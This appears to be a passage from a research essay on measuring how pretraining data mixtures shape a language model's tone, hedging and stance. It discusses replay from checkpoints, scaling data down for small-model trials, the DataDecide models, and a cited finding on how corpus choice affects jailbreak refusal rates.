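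They expect interference when a change affects a large part of the data or when two changes target similar behavior. Ordinary mixture changes often do both. For example, upweighting encyclopedias alters much of the corpus and could affect tone, hedging and stance together. The effects of two batches of political text would also be hard to separate, because a model that learns to oppose a tax may become more likely to oppose a welfare program.

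The method could still test whether stance follows the balance of argument in the corpus. Researchers could pick several dozen obscure local disputes, such as whether a certain town should move its market, and randomly assign each dispute a number of documents and a ratio of arguments for and against. One run would then provide dozens of comparisons. A single run couldn't show how a mixture affects the model's general tone, because it produces only one model with one default voice.

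### Shorter runs and smaller models

Another way to save computation is to repeat only part of pretraining. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to restart a model from a saved checkpoint, replay the original batches of text with chosen edits, and compare the result with the original model at the same later point. Researchers could remove the hedges from every forum post in those batches and leave the topics, sources and order alone, which is a much cleaner change than swapping one source for another. However, the training before the checkpoint would be unchanged, so a short replay might miss effects that take most of pretraining to develop.

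Small models are the most common shortcut, but differences in the number of passes over each source can distort the results. Suppose a developer plans a run of 6 trillion tokens and gives 3.7 billion tokens of encyclopedic text a weight of 0.5%. The model will train on each article about eight times. In a 100-billion-token trial with the same weights, a small model will train on only about one in seven of the articles, and only once on each.

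Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to shrink the source along with the run. The trial would then use about 62 million encyclopedic tokens and repeat them eight times. Reflection used the same method when testing data for Beam.

Matching the number of passes made a single short trial better at predicting the best mixture for Zhou and colleagues' larger models, with both biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, but worse for their 30-million-parameter model. They also kept the model size fixed between the short and long runs, and measured only prediction loss. A small model trained many times on a few articles may memorize their wording without its other writing becoming more encyclopedic, and nobody has tested whether hedging or stance transfers from small runs to large ones.

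### The DataDecide models

Much of the expensive pretraining that a factorial experiment needs has already been done. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. They released all 1,050 models, though only the largest size has three complete runs per corpus.

Some of the corpora suit this question well. One is Dolma without its Reddit posts, which comes close to testing the effect of forum text. Three others mix Dolma and DCLM-Baseline in different proportions. Two more keep the top 10% of the same web pages, one as ranked by the DCLM filter and the other by a version of that filter retrained on post-training data. Comparing these two would help measure how much assistants influence a base model through the selection of its data.

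Magnusson and colleagues scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and on programming problems, but not on tone or stance. The ranking of corpora at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better model at 1 billion about 80% of the time, but results on questions about social situations were hard to predict at any size. The standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some corpora, not far below the 3 points in the invented example.

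Other researchers have since tested whether the models refuse harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the 75 largest models the same safety training with two post-training seeds each, producing 150 assistants. The choice of corpus explained 49% of the variation in how often the assistants failed to refuse, the pretraining run 32%, and the post-training seed 19%. The estimates are imprecise (the interval for the corpus runs from 12% to 70%), but they show that comparing one assistant per corpus is risky, because chance differences between runs and seeds would contribute about as much variation as the corpus. Averaging over three pretraining runs with two post-training seeds each would cut the contribution of chance from 51% of the original variation to about 14%, while the corpus's contribution would stay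 at 49%.

No published study seems to have measured tone, hedging or moral stance in these models. Chang and colleagues also released their tuned versions, so researchers could estimate the mixture's effect before and after one tuning recipe without training anything. Measuring how the mixture and the tuning interact would require a second tuning recipe, which takes far less compute than new pretraining. Like other small models, these are probably better suited to studies that count hedges in their output than to studies that ask them about policy.

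With 25 corpora, researchers could also estimate the variation between seeds much better than with two. If that variation is similar across corpora, the interval in the invented example would narrow from ±7.7 points to ±5.6 for any pair of corpora. Fitting a straight line from pure Dolma through the three blends to pure DCLM-Baseline would use 15 models and narrow the interval to about ±5.0.
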